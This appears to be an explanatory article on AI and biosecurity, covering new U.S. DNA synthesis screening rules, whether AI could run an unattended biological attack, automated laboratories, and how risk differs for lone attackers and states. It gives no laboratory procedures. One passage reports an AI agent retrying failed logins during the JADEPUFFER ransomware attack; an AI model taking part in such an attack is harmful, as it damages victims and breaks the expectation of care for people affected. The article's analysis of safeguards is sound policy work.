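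Many suppliers screen voluntarily. Before the latest American policy, no country had a law requiring it, according to The Counterfactual's *S3741 and the art of not dying of*. The United States introduced rules for federally funded research in 2024 but paused them in May 2025.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stronger replacement. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check customers, screen all but very short orders with approved software, and report suspicious ones. The policy also requires new desktop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory to block any job that approved software hasn't cleared.

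Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The biggest gap in U.S. policy on screening DNA and RNA orders is that it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills before Congress would close much of this gap. One of them, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Hopkins (2026) reports in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar measures. Hopkins expects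 that American rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that scientists interviewed by *Science* welcomed the American policy but doubted that it was enough. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said it would make misuse harder, though he found some of the wording vague. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that the agency responsible for the standards might not get enough money to do the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules don't cover the many desktop machines already in use.

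### Could a biological attack run unattended?

In a fully autonomous biological attack, a person would give the order and AI would do everything else, including releasing the weapon. No public evidence suggests that AI can do this today.

AI can contribute most to the parts of the work done on a computer. Agents can search the literature, propose experiments, operate some design tools and analyse results. In automated laboratories, robots measure liquids, move samples between machines and record readings. Bengio and colleagues report that agents can automate repeated rounds of designing and testing proteins.

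This falls far short of an unattended attack. People generally still have to build the laboratory, restock it, repair broken machines and decide what to do when a result makes no sense. A robot set up to test one kind of sample can't switch to a different procedure as easily as an agent on a computer can switch to different software. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an October update to the first edition, said that AI was automating parts of biological research but people "remain essential for oversight and implementation".

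Hacking is much easier to automate than a biological attack because the whole attack can take place on computers. In the JADEPUFFER ransomware attack, the AI took 31 seconds to send a fix for a failed login. At that pace, an agent could make about 2,800 attempts a day. If a biological experiment takes a week, a laboratory that runs one at a time can do only 52 a year.

Automated laboratories can run many experiments at once, so the difference in speed is sometimes smaller than this. But each experiment still uses up supplies, and its result may be hard to interpret. A failed login usually produces an error message, while a failed experiment may produce nothing at all, and the cause could be contamination, a bad ingredient or a flawed design. A criminal also can't copy a laboratory the way they can copy an AI agent, hundreds of times for the price of computing power.

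Automation could still increase the danger without removing people entirely, because an attacker would need less practical skill if robots did more of the delicate work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* rates AI-run laboratory work as high risk, arguing that risk grows with autonomy. The rating is about what such systems might make possible and doesn't show that anyone has used one for an attack. Operators can reduce the risk by checking customers and reviewing their requests.

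Once someone has released a contagious disease, it spreads by itself, with or without AI. An attack could therefore do enormous harm even if people had to carry out every earlier step.

### Lone attackers and states

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. Of those surveyed, 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would do so within two or three years. They saw the main danger as AI helping less skilled people and states. The 70% includes people who only expect the risk to rise, and national security specialists do not necessarily have laboratory experience.

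Biologists and public health researchers from several universities, including Johns Hopkins and Oxford, also warned in *Science* that developers often release biological AI models without basic safety assessments.

Sceptics mostly accept that AI spreads knowledge but doubt that knowledge is the main obstacle. Jetelina argues in the Portside article that, for the foreseeable future, people will have to grow and handle pathogens in a laboratory. She also thinks it is very hard to overcome the trade-off between how deadly a virus is and how easily it spreads. Biologists still don't know whether engineered pathogens would be more dangerous than natural ones.

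Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* takes a position between the two. It finds no strong evidence in developers' tests that chatbots could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but attributes this largely to how little the tests revealed. It also concludes that Anthropic's decision to add stronger safeguards was largely justified. A RAND study calls the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable with the right safeguards, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

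People disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. A lone attacker usually lacks staff, equipment and expertise in several fields, so good advice could greatly increase their chance of success in relative terms, but that chance would be very low to begin with. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses test results to estimate how many people would die each year in epidemics started by lone attackers. It compares its author's estimates with those of six specialists and five expert forecasters, and says the assumptions need better evidence.

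A state can hire specialists and build its own laboratories, so it has less need for a chatbot's help, though AI could still save its scientists time. Suppose a state has a 90% chance of getting past each of the five barriers after intent, which gives it an overall chance of 59%. If AI raises two of those chances to 99%, the overall chance rises to 71%. That is only 1.2 times as high, compared with nine times for the lone attacker in the earlier example, but the state gains 12 percentage points, while the lone attacker gains about a quarter of a point.

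States also have stronger reasons not to attack. They have signed treaties, they can expect retaliation, and a contagious disease could spread back to their own people. Some have nevertheless run weapons programmes, including the very large one that the Soviet Union ran in secret through Biopreparat.

A trained scientist with a laboratory and harmful intent falls between these two kinds of attacker. They might already have most of the skills and materials, and use AI to fill gaps outside their field. Researchers would learn little about this person from tests on novices, and a check on their employer might raise no concerns.

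Chatbot refusals and DNA screening are therefore likely to work best against lone attackers. A government that makes its own DNA doesn't need an outside supplier, and it can run an open-weight model on its own computers. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether an outbreak was natural or caused by a lone attacker or a state.
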